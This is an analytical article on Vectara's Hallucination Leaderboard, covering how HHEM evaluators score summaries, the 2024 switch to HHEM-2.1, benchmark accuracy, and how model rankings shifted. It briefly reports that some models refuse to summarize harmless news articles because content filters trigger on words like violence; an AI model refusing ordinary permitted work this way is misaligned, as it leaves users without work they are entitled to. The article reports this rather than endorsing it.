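# Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard and the 2024 Change of Evaluator to HHEM-2.1

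## How the leaderboard produces a hallucination rate, and why its evaluator was replaced

Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard publicly ranks large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by how often they add unsupported statements when they summarize a document. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, started the leaderboard in November 2023. A second, much smaller model, the evaluator, compares each summary with its source and scores how well the source supports it. Vectara calls its evaluators HHEM, short for Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, after Simon Mark Hughes.

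On August 5, 2024, Vectara replaced the leaderboard's first evaluator, HHEM-1.0, with HHEM-2.1, and explained why in a blog post, *HHEM 2.1*. The change matters to anyone who quotes the rates because a rate depends on both the model that wrote the summaries and the model that scored them. Anthropic's Claude 2 had a rate of 8.5% in Vectara's launch post, *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, and 17.4% in the April 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023), the README file with the ranking. Its summaries averaged 87.5 words in both tables.

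### Unsupported is not the same as false

On the leaderboard, a hallucination is a statement in a summary that the source document does not support, whether or not it is true. Vectara's model card for HHEM-2.1-Open, the downloadable variant of the new evaluator, illustrates this with a source containing one false sentence, "The capital of France is Berlin". A summary that gives the capital as Paris is true but still a hallucination, and the evaluator scores it 0.0111 on a scale from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support).

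The same thing happens with ordinary news. One article in the original test set described plants that police had found in "an elaborate grow house" in a warehouse near Ashbourne. Google's PaLM wrote in its summary that police had found cannabis plants worth an estimated £100,000. The article didn't name the plant or give its value, and Vectara presented both additions as hallucinations, although cannabis is a fair guess.

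Vectara chose this definition because it makes the problem tractable. Vectara argues in the README that outsiders don't know what a model learned in training, and that a judge of truth in general would need to know at least as much as the models it judges. Given the source, the evaluator only has to compare two texts. The task also resembles retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers from documents fetched by a search step. Vectara calls the rate "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall". That claim is too strong, because the rate penalizes a model for silently correcting an error in its source but not for faithfully repeating it.

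### From a document to a rate

Vectara gives each model 1,000 short documents, each in the same prompt. The prompt describes the model as a chat bot that answers questions from data and instructs it to "stick to the answers provided solely by the text in the passage" and write a concise summary that covers the core information. Vectara sets the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to 0. The model therefore always picks the most probable next word, and a rerun should produce nearly the same summary.

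Some models refuse to summarize some documents. The documents contain nothing illicit, but a news story that mentions a violent act or a porn site can trigger a content filter. Vectara drops every document that any model refused, so that all models are compared on the same documents, and this leaves 831. It also filters out replies of a word or two. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) count a reply of five words or fewer as a refusal. A model's answer rate in the table is the share of documents it summarized.

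The evaluator then scores each remaining summary against its source. In its description of a later generation of the leaderboard, Vectara counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination. The rate follows by division:

hallucination rate = summaries scored below 0.5 ÷ all summaries scored

Each of the 831 summaries counts for 0.12 percentage points of a model's hallucination rate. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash led the April 2025 table at 0.7%, or six flagged summaries. The next two models, at 0.8%, had seven, so a single judgment by the evaluator can decide the order at the top of the ranking.

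The cut-off also discards information. When Vectara released HHEM-2.0, an intermediate version, it adjusted the scores to work as probabilities, so a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the summary is consistent with its source, according to Vectara's *HHEM v2*. If all of a model's summaries scored 0.8, about a fifth of them should contain a hallucination, but the model's hallucination rate would be zero because no score is below 0.5. The rate also doesn't reflect how bad a summary is, because a summary with one invented detail counts the same as a summary with ten.

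The hallucination rate doesn't measure the quality of a summary. A program that copied sentences straight from the source would have a rate of zero. Vectara concedes this in the README and advises against using the rate as a standalone measure. Short summaries don't guarantee a low rate. Google's Flan-T5-large averaged 21 words per summary and had a rate of 18.3%.

The README's count of 831 test documents is less certain than it looks. It covers only documents that every model summarized, so adding a model can only shrink the count or leave it unchanged. The launch table had 11 models, and the leaderboard had more than 130 by May 2025, with more added that summer, including GPT-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Yet the August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* still gives 831. Kimi K2 answered only 89.5% of the documents, so it must have failed on about 105, and the figure holds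 only if all of those were among the 169 already excluded. That is possible, since the same words may trigger many models' filters, but it seems likelier that Vectara fixed the set at some point or never updated the README's description.

Accounts also differ on where the documents come from. Vectara says in the README that they come mainly from the CNN / Daily Mail corpus, a standard collection of news articles for summarization research. Tamber and colleagues list BBC News, CNN, Wikipedia and the Daily Mail. Their list fits their length figures better, because a quarter of the texts have 42 words or fewer, far shorter than a typical CNN or Daily Mail story.

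### How the evaluator scores a summary

HHEM-2.1-Open is a classifier, which means it sorts its input into categories and doesn't generate text. It has about 110 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while leading language models have many billions. Vectara built it on Google's language model T5-base. The code on the model card uses the vocabulary of FLAN-T5-base, the version that Google trained to follow instructions.

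The evaluator takes two texts as input, the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. These terms come from natural language inference, the older research task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A fixed template combines the texts into a prompt to determine whether the hypothesis is true given the premise. The evaluator outputs one value for "hallucinated" and one for "consistent", and the value for "consistent" is the score.

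Order matters, because support runs in one direction. Vectara's model card has a pair of sentences that shows it:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I am in California | I am in United States | 0.6474 |
| I am in United States | I am in California | 0.1290 |

Being in California implies being in the United States, but the reverse does not hold. Both scores fall on the correct side of 0.5, though 0.6474 is low for such an obvious implication. Another example on the card comes from a real mistake. A news article described the actor Mark Wahlberg as a fan of the boxer Manny Pacquiao, and a language model reversed the relationship in its summary. HHEM-2.1-Open gives the reversed statement a score of 0.0543.

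### Why Vectara replaced HHEM-1.0

The first evaluator was also a small classifier, with 184 million parameters. It was built on Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-base, according to Vectara's repository *hallucination_evaluation_model* (2023). Plushcap, a site that indexes company blogs, dates the posts on the evaluator's successors, HHEM-2.0 and HHEM-2.1, to April 16 and August 5, 2024. Vectara used HHEM-2.0 in its commercial platform but kept the public ranking on HHEM-1.0 until August.

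| Evaluator | Released | Input length | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | November 2023 | 512 tokens | Anyone; open weights |
| HHEM-2.0 | April 2024 | No fixed limit | Vectara's customers |
| HHEM-2.1 | August 2024 | Up to 4,096 tokens on the leaderboard | Vectara's customers |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | August 2024 | No fixed limit | Anyone; open weights |

Vectara replaced HHEM-1.0 partly because of its limit on input length. The model could take in only 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It was a cross-encoder, a design that processes both texts as a single input, so the source and the summary together had to fit within that limit.

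Judging by the published lengths, between a quarter and a half of the leaderboard documents were too long for the 512-token limit. Tamber and colleagues report a median length of about 217 words, with a quarter of the documents above 424. At roughly 1.3 tokens per English word, 512 tokens hold about 390 words. A typical summary takes up 80 of those, which leaves about 310 for the source. Linear interpolation between the two published lengths puts the share of documents over 310 words at a little under 40%.

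For those documents, HHEM-1.0 presumably cut off the end of the article. If a summary correctly reported something from the last paragraphs, the evaluator would then wrongly flag it as unsupported. HHEM-2.1-Open has no such cap, but that does not make it equally good at every length. Vectara's later post *Hallucination Detection* notes that Google trained T5 mostly on short inputs. On one set of question-answering data, the open evaluator missed more hallucinations as the sources grew longer.

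Accuracy was the other reason for the change. Vectara reported gains in recall, the share of truly hallucinated summaries that the evaluator flags, and in precision, the share of flagged summaries that are truly hallucinated. Its example uses a short passage about the film *Boyhood*, which covers when the film was shot and its story of a boy, Mason Evans Jr., who grows up in Texas with divorced parents. The passage does not mention a director or a writer, but the summary says that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor.

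HHEM-1.0 scored this summary 0.9788, close to full support, while HHEM-2.1 scored it 0.2576. With the cut-off at 0.5, the old evaluator classifies the summary as faithful and the new one classifies it as a hallucination.

Vectara does not mention that its example rules out the 512-token limit as the cause of the error. The passage has only 35 words, so HHEM-1.0 had the whole text and still missed two additions. One was true, since Linklater did direct *Boyhood*, but the other was false, since he wrote it alone. This is a single case that the seller picked, so summaries with human labels are better evidence. On one such set, HHEM-1.0 flagged 9% of the hallucinated summaries and HHEM-2.1-Open flagged 32%.

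Of these two weaknesses of HHEM-1.0, lost text raises a model's hallucination rate by producing false alarms, and low recall lowers it by letting hallucinations through. So the reasons for the change are not enough to predict whether a given model would come out better or worse under HHEM-2.1.

Vectara also cites speed and cost as advantages over LLM-as-a-judge, the method of prompting a general language model to decide whether a text is faithful. RAGAS, a toolkit that uses this method, could take 35 seconds for one judgment with GPT-4 on a source of 4,096 tokens, while HHEM-2.1 took 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card. This difference explains why Vectara kept to a small classifier, but it is unrelated to the flaws in HHEM-1.0. Speed matters whenever the leaderboard changes evaluators, because every old summary needs a new score. For 130 models and 831 documents, that is about 108,000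 judgments. Run one after another, they would take about 44 days at 35 seconds each, or 18 hours at 0.6 seconds. Both estimates are too high because leaderboard documents are much shorter than 4,096 tokens, but HHEM-2.1 would still be much faster.

### Which evaluator computes the public rates

HHEM-2.1 and HHEM-2.1-Open are different models, and Vectara's own publications differ on which one scores the leaderboard. In the README, Vectara attributes the ranking to HHEM-2.1, "Vectara's commercial hallucination evaluation model", and mentions the open model separately as a variant. But Tamber and colleagues wrote in a May 2025 paper that the leaderboard relied on HHEM-2.1-Open. Nine of the paper's ten authors did the work at Vectara, and the paper links to the same GitHub page for the leaderboard.

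The paper's later version does not clear this up. In its abstract, published with the conference proceedings in November 2025, Tamber and colleagues refer only to "our HHEM hallucination detection model". On their conference poster, they describe HHEM as the original leaderboard's detector and report test results for HHEM-2.1-Open, without stating that the two are the same.

The README is the better authority because it contains the rates, Vectara named the commercial model there in both April and August 2025, and the August 2024 announcement is consistent with it. The published rates most likely come from HHEM-2.1, so tests of HHEM-2.1-Open are indirect evidence about them, though it is hard to judge how indirect. Before the release, Vectara told users on its forum that the open version would handle only English, unlike the model on its platform. Vectara has also published a detailed comparison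 of the open model with HHEM-2.3, a later commercial version built on a more advanced base model, which was far better at finding hallucinations.

Outsiders can repeat much of the procedure because the prompt, temperature, exact model names, source documents and model-written summaries are all public. The weights of HHEM-2.1-Open are a 439-megabyte download from Vectara's *hallucination_evaluation_model* repository, under a licence that permits commercial use, and the model runs on an ordinary desktop processor. Anyone can therefore rescore the published summaries, but the result will be HHEM-2.1-Open's rate, not the one in the table. Reproducing the table's rate requires HHEM-2.1, which Vectara has not released. Vectara's paying users cannot easily reproduce it either, because the platform now returns scores from HHEM-2.3. The training details are confidential, except that the open model's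 training data included part of RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs with human labels.

This is hard to reconcile with one of Vectara's arguments for using a model as the judge. Vectara writes in the README's FAQ that it wanted "a repeatable process that we can share with others", which human annotation could not offer. It had one with HHEM-1.0, because anyone could download the evaluator that produced the rates. Since August 2024 outsiders have had the documents and the summaries but not the judge. Vectara also keeps the articles private for the later generation of the leaderboard.

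## Tests of the evaluators on summaries with known labels

Researchers measure an evaluator's accuracy by running it on summaries that people have already labelled as faithful or hallucinated. They withhold the labels from the evaluator and count how often its classifications match them.

RAGTruth (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is one of Vectara's main test collections. It contains responses from six language models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2, that summarized news articles, answered questions from search results and described businesses. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported passages in each response, and responses on which they differed considerably received a third review. Details that were true but missing from the source counted as hallucinations, as they do on the leaderboard. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses, so the labels are good but not perfect.

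### What the measures mean

RAGTruth's test set has 900 summaries, six for each of 150 articles, and 204 of them contain a hallucination. HHEM-2.1-Open flagged 86 summaries, of which 65 were hallucinated and 21 were faithful. It passed the other 814, including 139 hallucinated ones. Vectara publishes only percentages, which these counts reproduce exactly.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
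| Recall | Share of hallucinated summaries that the evaluator flags | 65 ÷ 204 = 31.86% |
| Precision | Share of flagged summaries that are hallucinated | 65 ÷ 86 = 75.58% |
| Specificity | Share of faithful summaries that the evaluator passes | 675 ÷ 696 = 96.98% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | (31.86% + 96.98%) ÷ 2 = 64.42% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 44.83% |

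Plain accuracy would be misleading here because most of the summaries are faithful. An evaluator that labeled every summary faithful would be right 77% of the time while catching no hallucinations, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. F1 lies between precision and recall, closer to the lower of the two.

### The model card's comparison

On the model card for HHEM-2.1-Open, Vectara compares its two open evaluators with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. AggreFact-SOTA contains the summaries in the AggreFact benchmark by its newest models, T5, BART and Pegasus. RAGTruth-Summ and RAGTruth-QA contain RAGTruth's summaries and answers to questions, respectively. The table gives balanced accuracy, with recall in brackets.

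| Evaluator | AggreFact-SOTA | RAGTruth-Summ | RAGTruth-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | 78.87% (67.27%) | 53.36% (9.31%) | 52.58% (16.25%) |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.55% (68.48%) | 64.42% (31.86%) | 74.28% (54.38%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 72.19% (58.48%) | 58.49% (18.14%) | 56.16% (18.13%) |
| GPT-4 | 73.78% (53.03%) | 62.62% (26.96%) | 74.11% (56.88%) |

HHEM-1.0 did little better than guessing on RAGTruth. Of the 108 answers it flagged in RAGTruth's question-answering set, only 26 were hallucinated. HHEM-2.1-Open was much better on both RAGTruth sets but slightly worse on AggreFact-SOTA. It still missed about two in three hallucinated summaries on RAGTruth.

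The card's row for HHEM-1.0 on AggreFact-SOTA contains an error. It lists an F1 of 90.47%, a recall of 70.81% and a precision of 67.27%, but that recall and precision give an F1 of about 69%. The values are probably in the wrong columns. The card's other rows are consistent with a set of 330 hallucinated and 787 faithful summaries. With those counts, 90.47% fits as HHEM-1.0's specificity, 70.81% as its F1 and 67.27% as its recall, and the specificity and recall average to the card's balanced accuracy of 78.87%. The precision, which the card omits, would be 74.75%. The table above uses the corrected recall.

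After the correction, HHEM-2.1-Open's lower result on AggreFact-SOTA is explained by its wrongly flagging more faithful summaries, 121 compared with the old model's 75. It also caught more hallucinations, 226 compared with 222, although the card as printed implies that it missed more.

Vectara concludes that HHEM-2.1-Open outperforms GPT-4 on all three sets, but on RAGTruth-QA its lead in balanced accuracy is 0.17 percentage points, effectively a tie. GPT-4 caught 91 of the 160 hallucinated answers with 64 false alarms, and HHEM-2.1-Open caught 87 with 43. Catching one more would have raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.31 points and put it ahead.

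The lead on summaries is also fragile, because GPT-4's results vary widely between tests. Niu and colleagues report a recall of 97.6% and a precision of 31.5% for GPT-4-turbo on RAGTruth's summaries, while Vectara measured 26.96% and 82.09% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. In its August 2024 announcement, Vectara suggests that OpenAI's model updates caused the reversal and that it may show LLM-as-a-judge to be unreliable. But Niu and colleagues' figures imply a balanced accuracy of about 68%, higher than HHEM-2.1-Open's.

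### Why the choice of benchmark decides the result

HHEM-1.0 does better on AggreFact-SOTA and HHEM-2.1-Open does better on RAGTruth, so the benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the evaluators. The summaries in AggreFact-SOTA come from models older than ChatGPT, and Tamber and colleagues warn that newer models may produce subtler hallucinations. The models behind RAGTruth's summaries are closer in age to those on the leaderboard, and some of its articles come from the CNN / Daily Mail corpus, which the leaderboard also draws on.

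However, Vectara trained HHEM-2.1-Open partly on RAGTruth's training set. The test articles are separate, but the training set contains output from the same six models, labelled under the same rules. HHEM-2.0, which Vectara trained without RAGTruth, had a recall of only 10.78% on the summaries. It caught 22 of the 204, three more than HHEM-1.0 and far fewer than HHEM-2.1-Open's 65. Training on RAGTruth probably helped HHEM-2.1-Open, though the two evaluators may differ in other ways too.

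Training on RAGTruth doesn't make its test set easy, even for a much larger model. Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B, which has over 100 times as many parameters as HHEM-2.1-Open, on RAGTruth's training set. The model still missed 45% of the hallucinated summaries in the test set.

TofuEval is a cleaner test because Vectara has not reported training on it, though most of the training data is secret and may still overlap with it. It contains labelled dialogue summaries written by GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models of the ChatGPT era. Its meeting transcripts, however, resemble the leaderboard's documents less than RAGTruth's news articles do.

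Tamber and colleagues retested the evaluators on all three collections in 2025, adding two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini-high (o3-mini set to reason at length). Each evaluator judged the summaries both whole, as on the leaderboard, and claim by claim, after another language model had split the sentences into claims. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Evaluator | Unit judged | AggreFact-SOTA | RAGTruth-Summ | TofuEval-MeetingBank |
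|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | Summary | 78.9% | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| HHEM-1.0 | Claim | 76.0% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Summary | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Claim | 73.2% | 67.7% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | Summary | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | Claim | 75.9% | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| o3-mini-high | Summary | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% |
| o3-mini-high | Claim | 77.3% | 74.6% | 69.2% |

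HHEM-2.1-Open beat HHEM-1.0 by 13 points on whole summaries from TofuEval, a slightly bigger gain than on RAGTruth. This gain is the best evidence that the new evaluator is better, because the training overlap can't easily explain it.

The retest also contradicted Vectara's claim of an advantage over large language models. For whole summaries, the table shows results with a prompt from a 2023 paper by Zheheng Luo and colleagues, which was also the source of Vectara's GPT-4 prompt. With this prompt, GPT-4o beat HHEM-2.1-Open by almost 21 points on RAGTruth and 12 on TofuEval. With a different prompt, however, o3-mini-high fell to 69.2% on TofuEval, level with HHEM-2.1-Open. On FaithBench, a fourth set of deliberately difficult cases, no method in this comparison reached 70%.

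HHEM-2.1-Open nevertheless performs well for its size. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which is about 70 times larger, scored 63.7% on RAGTruth and 57.1% on TofuEval with the Luo prompt.

HHEM-1.0 rose from 53.4% to 66.2% on RAGTruth, almost level with HHEM-2.1-Open, when it judged each claim in a summary separately. Much of its weakness on RAGTruth therefore seems to come from scoring a whole summary at once, because one invented detail among several accurate sentences may barely lower the score. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) gives a similar explanation for HHEM's weak results on summaries.

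Splitting summaries into claims doesn't always help, though. When judging claims, HHEM-2.1-Open lost more than eight points on TofuEval, and GPT-4o and o3-mini-high did worse on all three sets, possibly because each extra claim is another chance for a false alarm.

The F1 values in the two publications are not comparable because Tamber and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages the F1 for hallucinated summaries with the F1 for faithful ones. The same verdicts by HHEM-2.1-Open on RAGTruth's summaries give an F1 of 44.83% on the model card and a macro-F1 of 67.1% in their paper.

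### The commercial evaluators

Less evidence is available about the commercial HHEM-2.1, the most likely source of the public rates. Vectara published the model's results in August 2024, mainly as charts, but wrote in the announcement that its F1 on RAGTruth was more than 30% higher than GPT-4's in relative terms. If GPT-4's F1 was the same as on the model card, the commercial model scored at least 53% on summaries and 75% on question answering, compared with 45% and 60% for HHEM-2.1-Open. The commercial model was therefore probably better, but F1 alone doesn't show how many hallucinations it missed.

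Vectara compared HHEM-2.1-Open with the later HHEM-2.3, dividing each collection by source length. Among RAGTruth's hallucinated summaries, HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8% in every length group, while HHEM-2.1-Open caught at most 37.7% in any group. HHEM-2.1-Open's median score for hallucinated summaries was at least 0.643, well above the cut-off of 0.5.

This comparison must have included some of the data used to train HHEM-2.1-Open, because Vectara kept at least 1,000 examples in each length group and RAGTruth's test set has only 900 summaries in total. The open model missed more than 60% of the hallucinated summaries even though it had been trained on some of the examples. HHEM-2.3 may also have been trained on some of them, but Vectara doesn't disclose whether it used RAGTruth to train that model.

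HHEM-2.3 also won on TofuEval, by smaller margins in balanced accuracy:

| TofuEval subset | Source length | HHEM-2.1-Open | HHEM-2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaSum | Under 4,608 characters | 71.57% | 78.48% |
| MediaSum | Longer | 62.58% | 78.2% |
| MeetingBank | Under 4,608 characters | 63.44% | 77.92% |
| MeetingBank | Longer | 78.6% | 86% |

The open model missed a larger share of hallucinations in longer texts on MediaSum, as it did on RAGTruth's question-answering data. Its recall fell from 52.6% to 32.8% on MediaSum but rose from 34.5% to 66.8% on MeetingBank. Vectara calls part of the MeetingBank result surprising and doesn't explain it.

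### Tests from outside Vectara

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Diagnosis*, tested an HHEM model with 110 million parameters, the same size as HHEM-2.1-Open. Their results on RAGTruth-QA imply that the model caught 83 of 160 hallucinated answers, close to the 87 implied by Vectara's figures. Vectara's numbers for the open model therefore appear to be reproducible.

Liu and colleagues' results imply that the model caught only 56 of the 294 hallucinated summaries (19%) in SummEval, a 2020 collection of 1,600 summaries. Like the summaries in AggreFact-SOTA, those in SummEval predate ChatGPT, yet recall was far below the 68% on AggreFact-SOTA. The age of the summarizing models therefore can't fully explain why benchmarks disagree.

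*HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher recall of 83.6% for HHEM-2.1-Open across summaries, question answering and pairs of sentences, but its accuracy of 74.9% placed it sixth of seven detectors. The top-ranked detector came from Quotient AI, where the paper's authors work.

The high recall is little evidence of similar recall on the leaderboard, because Emery and colleagues made their hallucinated summaries by pairing human-written summaries with unrelated documents. A detector often only has to notice that the two texts cover different subjects, whereas a language model's summary is usually about the right article and may get only a single detail wrong. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports the same divide for five other detection methods, whose F1 was above 0.8 on artificial hallucinations and below 0.7 on natural ones.

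HHEM did fairly well on another artificial set, the question-answering part of HaluEval, for which ChatGPT generated the hallucinations. It caught 67.2% of the hallucinated answers and passed 86.6% of the faithful ones, according to *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*.

In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, Sardana (2025) compared HHEM-2.1 with other detectors on six question-answering datasets and didn't name it among the best on any of them. The result is weaker evidence about faithfulness because Sardana counted every incorrect answer as a hallucination, whether or not the source supported it. The detector that did best overall comes from Cleanlab, which also hosts the study's code.

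Sardana took four of the six datasets from HaluBench and left out the rest of that suite because of "prevalent annotation errors". Judging by Liu and colleagues' list of HaluBench's datasets, the omitted ones were HaluEval and RAGTruth's question-answering data. If Sardana is right about the labels, some of the mistakes counted against evaluators on RAGTruth-QA are actually errors in the labels.

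## The same summaries scored twice: how rates and rankings moved

Vectara apparently scored the same summaries with both evaluators for at least six models, which makes the change of evaluator a natural experiment. The six models appear in both the table of November 1, 2023, which used HHEM-1.0, and the table of April 29, 2025, which used HHEM-2.1. Each model has the same answer rate in both tables and the same average summary length to a tenth of a word. New summaries would be unlikely to match that closely for six models, so Vectara probably kept the old ones and changed only the evaluator.

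| Model | Average summary (words) | Rate under HHEM-1.0 | Rate under HHEM-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.1 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 84.1 | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 84.9 | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 119.9 | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 82.1 | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Claude 2 | 87.5 | 8.5% | 17.4% |

The two lowest rates fell by 40% or more, Llama 2 70B's rose slightly, and the three highest roughly doubled. The gap between GPT-4 and Claude 2 grew from 5.5 percentage points to 15.6. Claude 2 seemed to hallucinate about three times as often as GPT-4 under HHEM-1.0 and almost ten times as often under HHEM-2.1, though the two versions apparently scored the same summaries.

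The other six models in the 2023 table can't be compared this way. Three of them, two from Cohere and one from Google, are missing from the 2025 table, and Vectara had moved to newer versions of GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral 7B. Vectara lists the same version of the sixth model, Google's PaLM (text-bison-001), for both tables. But the summaries can't be the same, because their average length grew from 36 words to 87 and the answer rate rose from 92.4% to 99.8%.

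Some of the published rates are impossible with the 831 documents that Vectara gives for both tables. For example, GPT-4o's rate can't be 1.5%, because 12 flagged summaries out of 831 round to 1.4% and 13 round to 1.6%. More than a dozen rates in the April 2025 table have this problem, as does Llama 2 7B's 5.6% in the 2023 table. Vectara may have computed some rates on all of a model's summaries, up to 1,000 of them.

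A switch from 831 documents to 1,000 could not have caused the pattern by itself. GPT-4's 3.0% would mean about 25 flagged summaries out of 831, while its 1.8% would mean only 18 out of 1,000, and adding documents can't reduce the number of flagged summaries. For Claude 2, HHEM-1.0 would have had to flag about 100 of the roughly 160 added summaries to produce the 2025 rate.

### Which models changed places

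Among the six models, only Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B swapped places, and they were close under both evaluators. But several comparisons that Vectara publicized in 2024 no longer held after the change.

Vectara's *HHEM* (2024), a short post from March of that year, ranked Claude 3 Opus slightly below Claude 3 Sonnet, although Anthropic presented Opus as the more powerful model. Vectara warned readers not to treat this order as definitive because the evaluation set was limited, and the order did reverse under HHEM-2.1, which gives Opus a rate of 10.1% and Sonnet 16.3%. The version names Vectara lists for both models date from February 2024, so the models were almost certainly the same in both rankings, though the summaries may not have been.

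Vectara also reported in March that both Claude 3 models were notably better than Claude 2 and more faithful than Google's Gemma. Gemma's rate was 7.5%, according to Vectara's *HHEM* post on that model, so both Claude 3 rates must have been lower. Sonnet's rate therefore more than doubled under HHEM-2.1. It is now only 1.1 points lower than Claude 2's and 1.5 points higher than Gemma-7B-it's, which is probably the model in the earlier post.

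Intel's Neural Chat 7B lost its lead over GPT-4, a much larger model. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?*, originally a Vectara blog post, reported Neural Chat in first place on the leaderboard with a rate of 2.8%, ahead of GPT-4 at 3%. Under HHEM-2.1, Neural Chat's rate is 2.6% and GPT-4's is 1.8%. The same article gives Google's Gemini Pro a rate of 4.8%, slightly better than Llama 2 70B's, but under HHEM-2.1 Gemini Pro's rate is 7.7%, clearly worse than Llama 2 70B's. These cases are weaker evidence than the table because they lack summary lengths, but they fit its pattern, in which the lowest rate fell and the higher ones rose.

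In May 2024, Vectara's *HHEM* post on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash described both as fast and cheap models that "hallucinate more". By April 2025, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5%, slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's 1.7%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was at 6.6%. Human annotators in *FaithBench* (2025) also found fewer hallucinations in GPT-4o's summaries than in Gemini 1.5 Flash's.

### Why the gaps widened

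A more accurate evaluator spreads the models out, even when their summaries stay the same. Let p be the true rate, the share of a model's summaries that really contain a hallucination. The evaluator catches some of those summaries and also flags some faithful ones by mistake:

flagged rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Vectara's results on RAGTruth's summaries provide values for the formula. HHEM-1.0 had a recall of 9.31% and a specificity of 97.41%, while HHEM-2.1-Open had a recall of 31.86% and a specificity of 96.98%. If a model hallucinates in 10% of its summaries, HHEM-1.0 would correctly flag 0.9% of the model's summaries and wrongly flag another 2.3%. The published rate would be about 3.3%, and most of the flags would be false alarms.

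| True rate | Flagged by HHEM-1.0 | Flagged by HHEM-2.1-Open |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 4.6% | 11.7% |

Two models whose true rates differ by 10 points would be only 0.7 points apart under HHEM-1.0 but 2.9 points apart under HHEM-2.1-Open. The formula multiplies every true gap by recall + specificity − 1, or twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1. An evaluator that only guesses has a multiplier of zero, so it gives every model the same rate. On these figures, the change of evaluator should have widened the gaps by a factor of 4.3, but the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 2 grew by a factor of 2.8.

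The formula explains the widening, but the RAGTruth figures can't be right for the leaderboard. They describe the open model, not the commercial HHEM-2.1, and come from different summaries. With these figures, HHEM-2.1-Open flags more summaries than HHEM-1.0 at every true hallucination rate, so no model's rate should have fallen. Even a model that never hallucinated would have a rate of 3.0%, yet the leaders are below 1%. HHEM-1.0's recall must also have been higher on the leaderboard, at least for some models, because it flagged 27.2% of the summaries by Google's PaLM-Chat. With a recall of 9.31% and so few false alarms, it could never have flagged more than 9.31%.

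The lowest rates probably fell because HHEM-2.1 raises fewer false alarms on the leaderboard's documents. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash had a rate of 0.7%, so at most 0.7% of its summaries can have been wrongly flagged. HHEM-1.0 probably raised more false alarms, because it couldn't process the end of a long article.

If HHEM-2.1 wrongly flagged 0.5% of faithful summaries and all the other figures stayed as they were on RAGTruth, the change of evaluator would lower the measured rate of a model with a true rate of 3% from 2.8% to 1.4%. It would raise the measured rate of a model with a true rate of 30% from 4.6% to 9.9%. The 0.5% is an assumption, but it produces the pattern in the table. Measured rates fall for models that rarely hallucinate because the change removes more false alarms than it adds correct detections, and they rise for the other models because the added detections outnumber the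 false alarms removed.

The published rates can't be converted into true rates without knowing how often the evaluator errs on the leaderboard's summaries. If its error rates matched those of HHEM-2.1-Open, Claude 2's 17.4% would correspond to a true rate of about 50%. With a recall of 75.8% (the lowest Vectara reports for the later HHEM-2.3 on RAGTruth's summaries) and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the true rate would be about 22%.

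### How much of the ranking is chance

Even a perfect evaluator would leave some uncertainty, because another set of articles would have given slightly different rates. The standard error, the typical size of this variation, depends on the rate p and the number of documents n. For a rate of 2% on 831 documents it is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 831) ≈ 0.49 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 1% to 3%. With 1,000 documents, the standard error would be 0.44 percentage points, so uncertainty about the true number of documents makes little difference.

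Because both rates in a comparison are uncertain, two models near 2% must differ by about 1.35 points before the gap is unlikely to be due to chance at the usual 95% level. GPT-4.1, which was in 23rd place in April 2025 with 2.0%, can't be distinguished at that level from any model between fourth place (0.9%) and 50th (3.4%). Gemini-2.0-Flash, the leader at 0.7%, can't be distinguished from the next 14 models, whose rates go up to 1.7%.

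This calculation treats the two models' errors as unrelated. If the same articles are hard for many models, comparing models article by article could separate some pairs that look tied here. Even so, Neural Chat's old 0.2-point lead over GPT-4 was far too small to mean much, and so is GPT-4o's 0.2-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo. The 6.2-point gap between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet is almost four times its standard error, so chance in the choice of articles is a poor explanation for it. An evaluator that makes more mistakes on one model's writing style could still produce such a gap, and adding articles would not remove it.

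### The new documents of late 2025

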